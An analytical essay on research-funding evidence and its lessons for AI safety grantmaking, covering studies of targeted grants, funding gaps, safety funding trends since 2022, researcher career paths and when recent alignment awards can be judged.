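In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 recipients of physics, engineering and bioscience grants from two British research councils. Recipients of targeted grants changed their topics more than similar recipients of open grants, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding ended.

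An earlier version of the study, in Madsen's thesis, gives the average similarity between the topics of each researcher's papers in different periods. A score of 1 means the mix of topics was identical.

| Papers compared | 900 targeted grants | 9,575 open grants |
|---|---|---|
| Before the grant, and produced by the grant | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Before the grant, and after it | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Produced by the grant, and after it | 0.60 | 0.65 |

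These averages could differ because the two kinds of grant went to different kinds of researcher. Madsen and Nielsen therefore matched recipients on their publications, citations, discipline and length of career, and on the size, type and source of the grant. In the matched sample, papers written during targeted grants were 0.084 less similar to the researcher's earlier work than papers written during open grants. After the grants, the gap was 0.021, so about a quarter of the extra change remained. A second statistical model gave smaller gaps, 0.055 during the grants and 0.015 afterwards, and the later gap was not clearly different from zero.

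Much of the rise from 0.57 to 0.74 may come from how the study counted papers, rather than from researchers returning to their old topics. Scores also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75, for recipients of open grants, who had chosen their own topics and so had no funder's priorities to abandon. The more likely explanation is that the papers "produced by the grant" came from a single project, while the papers before and after it came from everything the researcher was doing. One project covers fewer topics than a researcher's whole output. A professor who spent a third of the week on the project and never stopped working on older subjects would seem to have left them and come back.

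Comparing targeted grants with open ones gives a better measure of the funder's influence, because this problem affects both groups. The comparison suggests that targeted grants shifted researchers' topics slightly more than open grants did while the funding lasted, but had almost no effect afterward. Recipients also did not keep the funder's topic as a noticeable addition to their old ones, since their work was no more varied after a targeted grant than after an open one.

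The comparison has other limits. Researchers who chose to apply for targeted grants may have differed from the rest in ways that the matching missed. Some led several funded projects at once, so they were not always without funding after a grant ended. The study also had no group without grants, so it can't show how much topics would have changed anyway.

*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, published by the Research on Research Institute in February 2026, largely avoids the problem of comparing one project with a whole career. It covers grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Research Council of Norway, and tracks everything the lead researchers published before, during and after them. The institute found no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes of topic than open grants. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant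 did have a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole changed gradually, and by a similar amount under both kinds of grant.

This fits the British results well. Researchers apparently did the work the funder had paid for and continued most of their other research.

Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape* reported that targeted calls don't change what scientists study in the longer term. That is stronger than RoRI's own conclusion, which is that the effect depends on the programme and may not show up in publications. RoRI's analysis also left out patents, contracts and other work with people outside academia. The programmes had very different aims and designs, so a few could have worked even if the average effect was close to zero.

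A year earlier, Brady and colleagues had reported first results from the same project, which then also included the Novo Nordisk Foundation. These showed a close match between targeted funding and what researchers published. The two findings are compatible if funders mostly chose people who already worked on the topic, because their papers would match the call closely even if the grant changed their research very little.

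Winners of targeted NIH grants moved towards the topic of the call more than unsuccessful applicants did, but the difference had faded after five years, according to Mancuso and Broström's description of Myers's results. Myers counts those years from the award decision. The American Council on Science and Health says in its summary of Myers's working paper that these grants typically last four years. If so, the effect faded at about the time the last papers from the grants would have come out. Myers, quoted in the same summary, expects that lasting change would need "much larger, sustained levels of investments".

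### Applying without winning

Targeted calls for grant applications may change what applicants study, whether or not they win funding. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) studied 21 targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which supports science, engineering and medicine. It compared winners, rejected applicants and non-applicants in the same fields. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no more than rejected applicants.

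The 2023 version of Mancuso and Broström's study gives the size of these effects. The foundation received 1,234 applications between 2011 and 2018 and funded 152. In the five years after a call, applicants moved towards its topic by 0.123 standard deviations more than matched non-applicants. For rejected applicants alone, the gap with matched non-applicants was 0.116. The difference between winners and rejected applicants was −0.016, which was not statistically significant.

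Winners might have done the promised work but also used the money to publish on other subjects, which would have lowered their papers' average similarity to the call. The study found no sign of this, since winners did not publish significantly more papers than rejected applicants. But with only 152 winners, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the money. Some rejected applicants probably also found another funder for the same project, in which case the comparison is partly between two funded groups.

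Mancuso and Broström (2023) favored an application effect as the explanation, in which writing a proposal draws scientists into the subject. If they are right, most of the foundation's influence was on people it never paid, because 88% of applications were unsuccessful. A funder that counted only its grantees' later work would miss that influence.

Applicants may instead have been turning to the subject already, in which case the call didn't cause the change. The study matched applicants and non-applicants on their earlier papers, and the two groups had been moving in parallel before the call, which rules out shifts that were already visible in those papers. But the matching can't rule out interests that had not yet led to a paper, such as a project started six months before the call. The exact timing of the change is also unclear, because each year's similarity score is an average that includes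 papers from the years on either side.

Applicants who passed the foundation's first screening moved slightly more than those who did not, which fits both explanations. They may have put more effort into their proposals and so learned more from writing them, or they may have already started on the subject, which would probably have made their proposals better.

The 2026 version is more cautious than the earlier one. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have definitively separated the effect of the funding process from the effect of who takes part in it. A funder could separate the two by inviting a random half of the eligible scientists to apply and following both halves. If the invited half moved further towards the topic, prior interest could not be the reason, because both halves would have started with the same amount of it.

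In their 2023 analysis of the Swedish data, Mancuso and Broström also found that early-career winners, especially men, tended to move away from the topic more than rejected applicants did. The evidence is weak, because the main effect was only marginally significant and they had tested many subgroups. They suggest that the foundation may have favoured projects that were already under way, and that the winners turned to something new some time after getting the grant.

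### Programmes that look for newcomers

The most encouraging result comes from clean energy. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the papers of scientists funded by the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with those of matched scientists. After the award, the funded scientists' research moved closer to the topic of the grant than the matched scientists' research did.

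The effect was largest for the Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), which tries to attract scientists who are new to clean energy. General calls from the National Science Foundation had a smaller effect. Popp and colleagues conclude that an agency can bring new researchers into a subject.

It is less clear whether those researchers stay on the new topic. The period after an award presumably includes years when they were still spending the money and had to work on the topic. The result therefore shows that a grant can move researchers to a topic, but not that they stay after the grant ends.

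ARPA-E's advantage may also come partly from what its recipients worked on before. A chemist who has never worked on energy can move much closer to a funding call about solar cells than someone who has already studied them for ten years. A funder that aims to recruit new people should still want the larger shift. But the chemist also has an established subject to return to, so newcomers could easily have both the largest initial change and the highest rate of reversion.

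Targeted calls don't necessarily attract newcomers. In Myers's data, 19.5% of applications to the NIH's targeted calls came from people the agency classed as new investigators, meaning they were new to leading NIH projects, compared with 25.9% of applications for open grants. Some of these new investigators may have worked on the topic of the call for years. Even so, a call that rewards a long record in a subject will tend to select people who are already willing to work on it.

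### Why the results differ

| Funder | Comparison group | Measure | Effect of targeted funding | After the money stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | Unsuccessful applicants | Similarity to the call | Winners moved more for a time | Difference had faded five years after the award |
| Two British research councils | Recipients of open grants | Change from earlier topics | Somewhat larger change | About a quarter of the difference remained |
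| Swiss and Norwegian funders | Recipients of open grants | Change in all published work | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research | Rejected applicants and non-applicants | Similarity to the call | Applicants moved more than non-applicants, but winners no more than rejected applicants | Not measured separately |
| US Department of Energy and National Science Foundation | Matched scientists | Similarity to the grant topic | Recipients moved more, especially under ARPA-E | Unclear |

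The studies contradict each other less than their headline results suggest, because they compare recipients with different people. The American energy study compares recipients with matched scientists, so the difference could include the effects of the money, of applying and of any interest the recipients already had. The Swedish study found a similar difference between applicants and non-applicants, but the difference disappeared when it compared winners with rejected applicants, who had presumably been interested too.

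The Swiss and Norwegian study compared targeted grants with open grants, so it might find no difference even if both kinds had changed what researchers worked on. Researchers with open grants also have money for a new project, and many use it to try something different.

The NIH and Swedish results are harder to reconcile, since both studies compared winners with unsuccessful applicants. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the NIH may be a special case, or that the results may differ because the studies measured similarity differently. Rejected applicants in Sweden may also have found it easier to get other funding. A biomedical laboratory that can't buy the equipment for a new subject has little choice but to stay with the old one.

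Programme design probably explains some of the variation too. ARPA-E looked for people from outside the field and had the largest effect among the American energy programmes. The British councils mostly funded researchers whose earlier work was fairly close to the new project, and the effect was small. None of the five studies gives good evidence that a single targeted grant permanently changes the direction of an established scientist's work, but the evidence for a temporary change is much stronger.

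### Whether funding produces new doctoral students

A grant can expand a field even if the professor returns to an earlier subject, because it may pay for students who would otherwise have studied something else. *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with American doctoral dissertations on energy technologies from 1980 to 2020. Between 40% and 60% of the Department of Energy's research funding goes to higher education, so a change in its budget could plausibly affect how many students universities train.

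Comparing budgets with dissertations directly would be misleading because, if solar power starts to look promising, the government may spend more on it and students may choose it for the same reason. Dugoua and colleagues therefore used the difference between what the department requested for each technology and what Congress gave it. They removed the part of this difference that they could predict from the request, the technology and the party in power. The rest should mostly reflect political accidents. They give the example of Pete Domenici, a senator from New Mexico, which has two of the department's national laboratories.

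In the study's preliminary results, a 10% increase in the accumulated funding for a technology led to about 2% to 4% more dissertations on it. Each additional dissertation cost $3 million to $6 million, but that money paid for research, equipment and staff as well as training. The same funding also produced additional patents at an estimated $1 million to $2.5 million each.

Paying students directly should be a cheaper way to get more of them. The Open Phil AI Fellowship cost about $220,000 per fellow, so it would match the lower figure of $3 million if only one fellow in 14 took up alignment because of the award. It could do considerably worse if most fellows would have chosen the same topic anyway, as many may have.

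The energy estimates depend on the assumption that Congress knew no more than the department about which technologies were about to succeed. The count of dissertations is also rough. Dugoua and colleagues identified energy research by searching for words in titles and abstracts. When they checked this method against official patent categories, it found only 36% of the energy patents, and 62% of the patents it selected were about energy. Some students may also have mentioned energy in their abstracts because their supervisor had energy money. Dissertations also can't show whether people stayed in a field after graduating.

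### What carries over to AI safety

The preference for familiar work almost certainly applies to AI safety too. Professors will mostly apply to alignment calls that suit research they are already doing. In interview studies that Madsen reviews, researchers described tailoring their proposals to a funder's priorities. A broad call makes it easier to find a match. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call listed 21 research areas, so many machine-learning professors could have found one that required only a small change to their work.

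The price of $1 million a year probably doesn't apply to AI safety. A machine-learning researcher who starts to study safety can usually keep the same programming tools, computers and language models, so the change is much smaller than equipping a laboratory to work on a new disease. Even so, the roughly $60,000 a year that a typical Future of Life Institute project received in 2015 was probably too little to redirect many established professors.

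AI safety's rapid growth could make its researchers less likely to return to their old subjects than the British researchers were. The British researchers went back to subjects that still had journals, students and funders. A professor who took up AI safety in 2020 would have found it much easier to continue five years later, when the field was many times larger. But growth also attracts researchers who never had a safety grant, so a comparison group is even more important than in a stable field.

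The methods used in the other studies rely on publications, so they miss anyone who joins a company and stops publishing. This was mostly not a problem in the fields those studies covered, but it is in AI safety because AI companies' demand for researchers is high. Results for researchers who stay in universities may therefore not represent everyone the grants funded.

Dugoua and colleagues cite an older argument by the economist Austan Goolsbee that if the number of researchers can't grow quickly, research subsidies may mainly raise their wages. Alignment funders compete with some of the richest companies in the world for people who understand machine learning, so larger grants for experienced researchers could partly just raise their pay. Doctoral fellowships and training programmes avoid some of this problem by increasing the number of qualified people, provided those people would not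 have qualified anyway.

The application effect may be the most useful idea for alignment funders to test. If the Swedish pattern held, some of the 260 or so applicants whom the Future of Life Institute turned down in 2015 would also have moved towards AI safety. They might have moved less than the Swedish scientists did, because few other funders supported the subject then. The institute could test this by comparing the later papers of winners, unsuccessful applicants and similar researchers who never applied.

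## How researchers carry on or leave when the money stops

The studies of targeted grants mostly followed professors, who kept their salaries when the grant ended. Many other people on AI safety awards, including the postdocs whom professors hire, lose their pay when the money stops.

### Six routes after the award end

| Route | Does it need another award? | What may last |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal by the same funder | Yes | The group and its skills, until the next decision |
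| A grant from another funder | Yes | The same, with less dependence on one funder |
| A salaried safety job | Not directly, though the employer may need grants | The person's work, but not always the old group |
| Unpaid or part-time work | No | Knowledge and contacts, with fewer hours of research |
| Return to the old topic | No | Courses, papers and the ability to come back |
| Exit from research | No | Finished results, and skills that other safety jobs may need |

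AI safety work that depends on winning another grant can end in any year when funders do badly. A group funded by four grants in a row has a longer record than a professor who uses ordinary university money to keep one doctoral student on AI safety, but the professor's work is less likely to stop next year.

Researchers with salaried jobs can still depend on grants, because their employers may have to apply for them. Most of the fellows Christopher Clay found working in the field were at non-profits, many of which rely on donors. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

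Renewal seems to keep scientists on their subject. *The influence of grant renewal on research content* (Li and Bai, 2025) compared scientists who renewed their first major NIH grant with similar scientists who did not. Those with renewed grants were less likely to switch topics, covered a narrower range of subjects, and produced more novel work. Some of this difference probably existed before the renewal, because scientists who plan to change subject have less reason to apply for one.

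### When a renewed grant arrives late

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines how a break in funding affects everyone in a laboratory, including students and technicians. It looks at the R01, the NIH's most common research grant, which usually lasts four or five years. A professor can then apply to renew it, but the new money sometimes comes late, for instance because Congress has not passed a budget. About a fifth of the R01s renewed between 2005 and 2018 had a gap of more than 30 days, and the median length of these gaps was 88 days.

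Tham and colleagues linked university payment records to tax data for about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01 grant from the NIH, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one. The NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, but some grants had a gap in funding before renewal. The researchers measured how people's jobs and earnings changed after a gap, compared with the changes in laboratories without one.

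In laboratories with one R01 grant, a funding gap raised the share of people with no recorded US earnings by 3 percentage points over the following five years. Tham and colleagues describe this as an increase of almost 40%. The share rose from 4.2% to 12.3% in laboratories without a gap, and 3 points is 37% of that rise. The effect was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs and close to zero for faculty. About half of the extra people without US earnings did not appear in the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country.

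People who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than they would have without the gap. For faculty, the drop was again small, at about 5%, and not statistically significant. These estimates cover only people with US earnings in every year after the gap. The gap may have affected who met that condition, so the true drop could be somewhat larger or smaller.

The effect on university employment was large at first but did not last. Just after the funding gap, people in the affected laboratories were 5 percentage points less likely than people in other laboratories to work at an American university. Within about two years, people from the other laboratories had left universities in similar numbers. An evaluator who checked after one year would have overestimated the gap's lasting effect, because many of the people who left would soon have left anyway.

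In laboratories with several R01s, a funding gap had no detectable effect on employment and little or none on earnings, probably because the professor could pay people from another grant. A second grant might protect an AI safety group in the same way, but the laboratories with several R01s were also about twice as large as the others and may have had other advantages.

The study does not show what happens when a funder refuses to renew a grant, which is the more common outcome. Only about 20% of R01 renewal applications succeed in a given year. A refusal presumably does more damage than a three-month delay. Machine-learning researchers can also find other work more easily than most biologists, so a gap in safety funding might leave fewer of them unemployed but lead more of them to change subjects.

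The most useful result for anyone evaluating AI safety grants is that the professors who held the grants kept their jobs, while some of their students and postdocs left. A follow-up of the professors alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Extra papers and later grants

Grants have effects beyond the year in which they fund a researcher. Heyard and Hottenrott found that Swiss grant winners published about one more article than matched rejected applicants in each of the three years after a funded year. In one of their models, an average researcher published 5.6 articles the year after a funded year and 4.6 the year after an unfunded one.

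Heyard and Hottenrott count the three years of extra work from any funded year, which may not be the last year of the grant. In a four-year grant, for example, the year after the first is still funded. They also count articles on any subject, so the extra papers show that the grants made researchers more productive, but not that the researchers stayed on the same topic without them.

Heyard and Hottenrott stopped at three years partly because later grants may affect the results after about four. Suppose a grant adds one paper a year while it lasts and nothing afterwards, and that five years later half of the original winners have a new grant but only a fifth of the rejected applicants do. The winners would then publish 0.3 more papers a year on average. A study could report this as a lasting effect of the first grant, although the new grants paid for all the extra papers.

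Excluding everyone who won a later grant would not show whether the work would survive without more funding, because the remaining winners would be those who had failed to get more money, and they would probably be weaker than the average winner. The total effect of a grant, including later grants, is still useful to a funder that wants to launch careers, but it can't show this either.

Swiss researchers could also keep working between grants more easily than many people in AI safety, because core funding makes up more than 70% of Swiss universities' income.

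### Safety funding since 2022

A researcher's chance of a second AI safety award has depended heavily on when the first one ended. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* added up Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety work, using the funder's public database. Excluding evaluations, which test what AI models can do, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

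These figures are rough because the analysis classified most grants by name alone and contains acknowledged errors. Leaving out evaluations also makes a large difference, since evaluations received 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical safety in 2024 by the time of the analysis. A theorist would have found it much harder to apply for that money than a researcher who tested language models.

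Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its funding over the previous year or two. His team had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If he is right about the shortage, some researchers whose awards ended in 2024 may have left because a funder had too few staff to assess them, rather than because they had lost interest or done poor work.

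Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was a clear change of direction. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, puts the planned spending at roughly $40 million, possibly substantially more. By mid-2026 the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, was spending far more on AI safety as a whole. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports $400 million in public grants in 2025 and estimates about $1 billion for 2026. These totals include policy work and field-building, so they are not comparable with the $62 million for 2022.

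Most of this money probably goes to organisations. The bulletin lists 226 grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, averaging almost $1.8 million each. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many of the MATS scholars who stayed on in 2024, gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000. The bulletin estimates that the fund gives about $3 million a year, less than in the past, and says payments may be late while the fund reorganises.

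Other funders have made up some of the difference. Manifund, a platform on which individual grantmakers choose projects, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. BlueDot Impact began making small grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind*. It is a good time to start an organisation, but someone who needs six months' pay to finish a project may still struggle to find funding.

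The British government's plans have changed too. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first Alignment Project awards, it said the next round would open in summer 2026, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* gave the same timing in March. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grant programmes. For now, the first recipients have lost one obvious source of follow-on funding.

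Two smaller schemes would not cover a gap in a researcher's pay very well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project but normally pays monthly in arrears, so the host institution has to cover salaries first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the AI company's own model-training service, which are useful to people who already have a salary.

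Future funding depends partly on the value of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, Stan reports. Only some of that would go to AI safety. Anthropic went public in November 2026. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, also has a stake in Anthropic. The stake was likely to be worth billions, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

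Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Someone who commented on a draft asked Claude how likely this was and got an estimate of 10%, which was lower than the commenter would have guessed. Safety researchers would be badly exposed to such a crash, because companies might cut jobs just as donors had less to give. Another comment was that funding might matter less after a crash. That could be true for reducing the risks from AI, if AI progress slowed, but it would not help someone whose grant was about to end.

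### Leaving after nine months of funding

A researcher in southern Japan described leaving the field in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He had spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, supporting himself for part of that time with a part-time job. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. His pay was $5,000 a month, which also had to cover his social insurance and any periods without work.

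When his money ran out, one researcher applied to two funds, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp had accepted him and chosen his research proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find money to live on during the camp. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely, and for family reasons he did not want to move.

He blamed himself more than the funders. By his account, he knew too little mathematics and machine learning, moved between projects too often, worked inefficiently and had not built good enough relationships with people who could vouch for him. He thought he could have gone back to part-time work, filled the gaps and tried again. But after four years of doing what he felt he should do, he wanted to do something he enjoyed, such as software development.

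More money would probably have kept him in research longer, but it's unclear whether he would have stayed for good. When his funding ended, he had to decide whether to continue, and several other problems influenced his decision. An evaluator who recorded only "lost funding" as his reason for leaving would miss most of those problems.

His research career ended, but he did not leave the field completely, and some of what he had learned about it was presumably still useful. By October 2020 he was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp. His profile beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* now points to projects that "we're sponsoring" through an organisation called Ashgro. Those projects appear in the 2025 recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk.

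### Hiring in 2026

A researcher without another grant needs a job, and junior jobs are hard to get. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the field has many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, so organisations prefer to hire people who can work on their own from the start. More funding would not quickly solve this, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well.

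The employers interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted, and learned more from these than from publications or job interviews. A fellow who has worked closely with a known mentor therefore has an advantage over someone who spent the same time working alone on an individual grant, even if their research is equally good. The researcher in Japan came to much the same conclusion about his own applications.

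Many safety jobs at the largest AI companies involve building safeguards into products, and the companies tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. Employers also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the technical work. They expected to need more people who can choose promising research directions, direct AI systems, manage projects or explain technical work to policymakers.

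The MATS report summarizes impressions, and MATS benefits if employers value fellowships. Its author, John Teichman, said that MATS had not formally checked how accurate its previous 2024 report had proved. Still, if the findings are right, someone who would have got a junior research post in 2023 might need a second fellowship in 2026.

### When researchers move to companies

Companies want to hire established academics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to AI companies and non-profits. The average computer science PhD student receives about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, and universities can't afford to train the largest models. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced systems, but some company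 employees report having little more access than academics.

A professor who joins a company's safety team is still working on AI safety, and may have more influence over widely used systems. But outsiders may learn less about the work. According to an article in Transformer, companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind restricted what staff could publish from about 2022. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. The article is based on interviews and doesn't count the academics who have moved to companies, so it can't show how much these moves have reduced public research.

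Teaching may suffer more than publishing. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that universities were not short of students who wanted to study AI safety. If the field lacks supervisors instead, a professor's departure could prevent several students from entering it. Companies such as Anthropic replace some of this training by mentoring fellows, but a four-month fellowship is much shorter than a doctorate.

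People also move between other kinds of employer and keep working on AI safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move from research at a funder to work on the character of Claude. A researcher at UK AISI announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit to study alignment.

### Award terms that might help

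A longer award delays the point at which a researcher has to find more money. This matters for a doctoral student, who may need five years to finish, but there is less evidence that it changes what established researchers do. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors how they would respond to hypothetical grants of randomly chosen sizes and lengths. Longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects. Realistic changes to a grant's size or length, such as 15% to 30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

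Myers and Tham also estimated how professors weigh money against time. On average, the professors valued a grant in proportion to

A^0.8 × D^0.2

where A is the amount and D is the number of years they have to spend it. For a grant of $300,000 over three years, which is typical at these universities, the formula implies that a professor would give up only about $21,000 for a fourth year. Somebody who lives on a stipend might value time far more highly, and the survey did not include such people.

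Real grants make it hard to isolate the effect of length, because longer grants are usually larger too. Myers and Tham describe an earlier study of biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity whose grants are larger, longer and less restrictive than the NIH's. The scientists it funded produced more high-impact papers and were more likely to change direction. That freedom may be good for science, but it may not help a funder keep people in AI safety.

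Bridge funding, which pays people between one grant and the next, is probably the cheapest option. Tham and colleagues report that, a year before its grant expired, a typical laboratory with one R01 spent $13,900 a month on pay. Covering that pay for the median gap of 88 days would cost about $40,000, or roughly 8% of the NIH money such laboratories received in a year. The six professors they interviewed said that universities' own bridge funding was usually too small to keep people.

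Bridge funding would have to come early. Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that people start leaving as soon as their jobs look uncertain. One professor lost a technician who had found another job before the renewed grant arrived, and another had to warn staff six months ahead if there was no money for their posts. Even without bridge funding, funders could reduce this problem by deciding on renewals at least six months before an award ends. The study shows that gaps are harmful, but it did not test early decisions or bridge funding, and bridge funding would only postpone the problem for researchers who have no later grant coming.

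Holding several grants that end at different times might also help, as it seems to have done in the larger NIH laboratories. It would protect researchers less if all the grants came from donors whose wealth depended on AI companies.

The most durable arrangement is a post that the host institution pays for after the grant ends. Faculty in the NIH study were largely unaffected by funding gaps, probably because many had long-term contracts or university salaries. Funders could pay for the first few years of a post in AI safety if the university agreed to pay after that. But a researcher with a permanent contract can still change topic, and professors in other sciences mostly went back to their earlier subjects after targeted grants. The agreement would work better if the university hired someone who already specialised in AI safety and made teaching the subject part of the job.

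## When the awards of 2023 to 2025 can be judged

Since 2023, funders have paid for much more academic AI safety research than they did in 2015, but nobody can yet tell whether the recipients will stay with the subject. Many of them are still spending the money. An evaluator can work out the earliest date for judging an award by adding up five things:

decision date + delay before work starts + award length + time observed afterwards + publication delay

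Suppose a professor started a three-year award in November 2023, so that it ends in November 2026. Two years of observation last until November 2028, and papers on work from the end of that period will take another six to twelve months to appear. The award can therefore first be judged between May and November 2029.

One real award, for Augusta University's share of the project *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, has almost exactly these dates. It began on 1 December 2023 and was due to end on 30 November 2026. The project develops ways to check the safety of systems such as self-driving cars.

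Observing researchers for two years after an award ends is a compromise. After one year, a professor may still be publishing results that the award paid for. Waiting four years would give a firmer answer, but that answer would not be available until 2031.

A publication delay of six to twelve months is reasonable in machine learning, where researchers usually post papers online before a conference accepts them. Other subjects are slower. *Economic Analysis of Scientific Publications and Implications for Energy Research and Development* (Popp, 2016) found lags of up to ten years between government funding for energy research and publication. Those lags include the time spent on the research, so they overstate the publication delay. Even so, economists and mathematicians, whom the Alignment Project also funds, may well need an extra year or two unless the evaluator counts their working papers.

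### The main calls

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran its programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the partners planned to spend $20 million over two rounds. Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years or $1.5 million over four. NSF (2023) announced the first awards, totalling $10.9 million for 11 projects, on 31 October 2023.

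OpenAI took applications for its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants program until 18 February 2024 and promised to reply within four weeks. The student fellowships were initially for one year. According to a copy of OpenAI's call for applications on Grantable, a site that lists funding opportunities, the larger grants were to last one to two years.

Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) named 27 projects in February 2025 but did not give their length. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Safety Science*, a later call under the same programme, offered up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months, so one to two years is a fair guess for the length of the earlier awards.

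Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research closed on 15 April 2025. The funder aimed to decide within about two months of each application.

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 and planned to make decisions that November, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. It announced the first 60 grants in February 2026. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects funded directly by UK AISI last 4 to 6 months, and that projects in the programme generally last 6 to 24 months.

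| Call | Decisions | Award length | Expected end | Ended by December 2026? | First judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, first round ($10.9 million) | October 2023 | Up to 3 or 4 years | Late 2026 or late 2027 | Three-year awards only, unless extended | 2029 or 2030 |
| NSF, second round (about $10 million planned) | Mid-2024, estimated | Up to 3 or 4 years | 2027 or 2028 | No | 2030 or 2031 |
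| OpenAI ($10 million) | March 2024 | 1 to 2 years | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Probably, unless renewed or extended | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| Schmidt Sciences ($10 million) | February 2025 | Not stated, 1 to 2 years assumed | Mid-2026 to mid-2027 | Probably some | Late 2028 to mid-2030 |
| Open Philanthropy (about $40 million planned) | By about June 2025 | Typically 6 months to 2 years | Early 2026 to late 2027 | Shorter projects | Late 2028 to late 2030 |
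| Alignment Project (£27 million) | From November 2025, as planned | 4 to 24 months | Mid-2026 to early 2028 | Shortest projects | Late 2028 to early 2031 |

The dates for NSF's first round come from actual awards. Those for the other calls, except NSF's second round, are based on work starting three months after the decision. None of the dates includes an extension. American universities commonly get an extra year to spend a grant without receiving more money, which would move the first NSF judgments from 2029 to 2030. UK AISI requires recipients to finish within the period in their funding agreement, though applicants could allow time for hiring in their proposed schedules.

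Awards from the same round can end months apart. Arizona State University's share of *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, another of NSF's first 11 projects, runs until September 2027, ten months after Augusta's. If an evaluator checked every recipient on the same date, some would have had much longer than others to leave AI safety after their awards ended.

None of the five funders appears to have published a follow-up on what these recipients did after their awards. For most of the awards, a follow-up would have been too early.

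The newer awards should be a better test than the 2015 grants of whether money can redirect a laboratory, because many are larger. NSF's first projects received about $1 million each, or $250,000 to $330,000 a year if they lasted three or four years, compared with about $60,000 a year for a typical Future of Life Institute project. But several of the NSF projects divide their money between universities, so each laboratory receives less than the project total. A four-month award can hardly test whether a professor returns to an earlier subject, because the professor may never have stopped working on it.

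### Signs before the money runs out

While an award is still running, the most useful signs that a researcher will continue in AI safety are commitments that outlast the award. UK AISI will fund a doctoral student on an Alignment Project grant only for the length of the project, and it does not intend to cover a full four-year PhD. A professor who takes on a new student therefore has to find money for the later years. Taking on a student is better evidence that the professor will continue the work than hiring a postdoc whose contract ends with the grant.

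A new course is a good sign if the department has added it to the regular timetable, and a better one if somebody else could teach it. Further applications for safety grants are also a good sign. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences managed a joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which offered up to $1 million over one or two years. Earlier recipients who applied presumably wanted to continue, though some may mainly have wanted to keep their staff. A safety proposal to a funder with no special interest in the subject would be stronger evidence, because the professor could have proposed work on something else.

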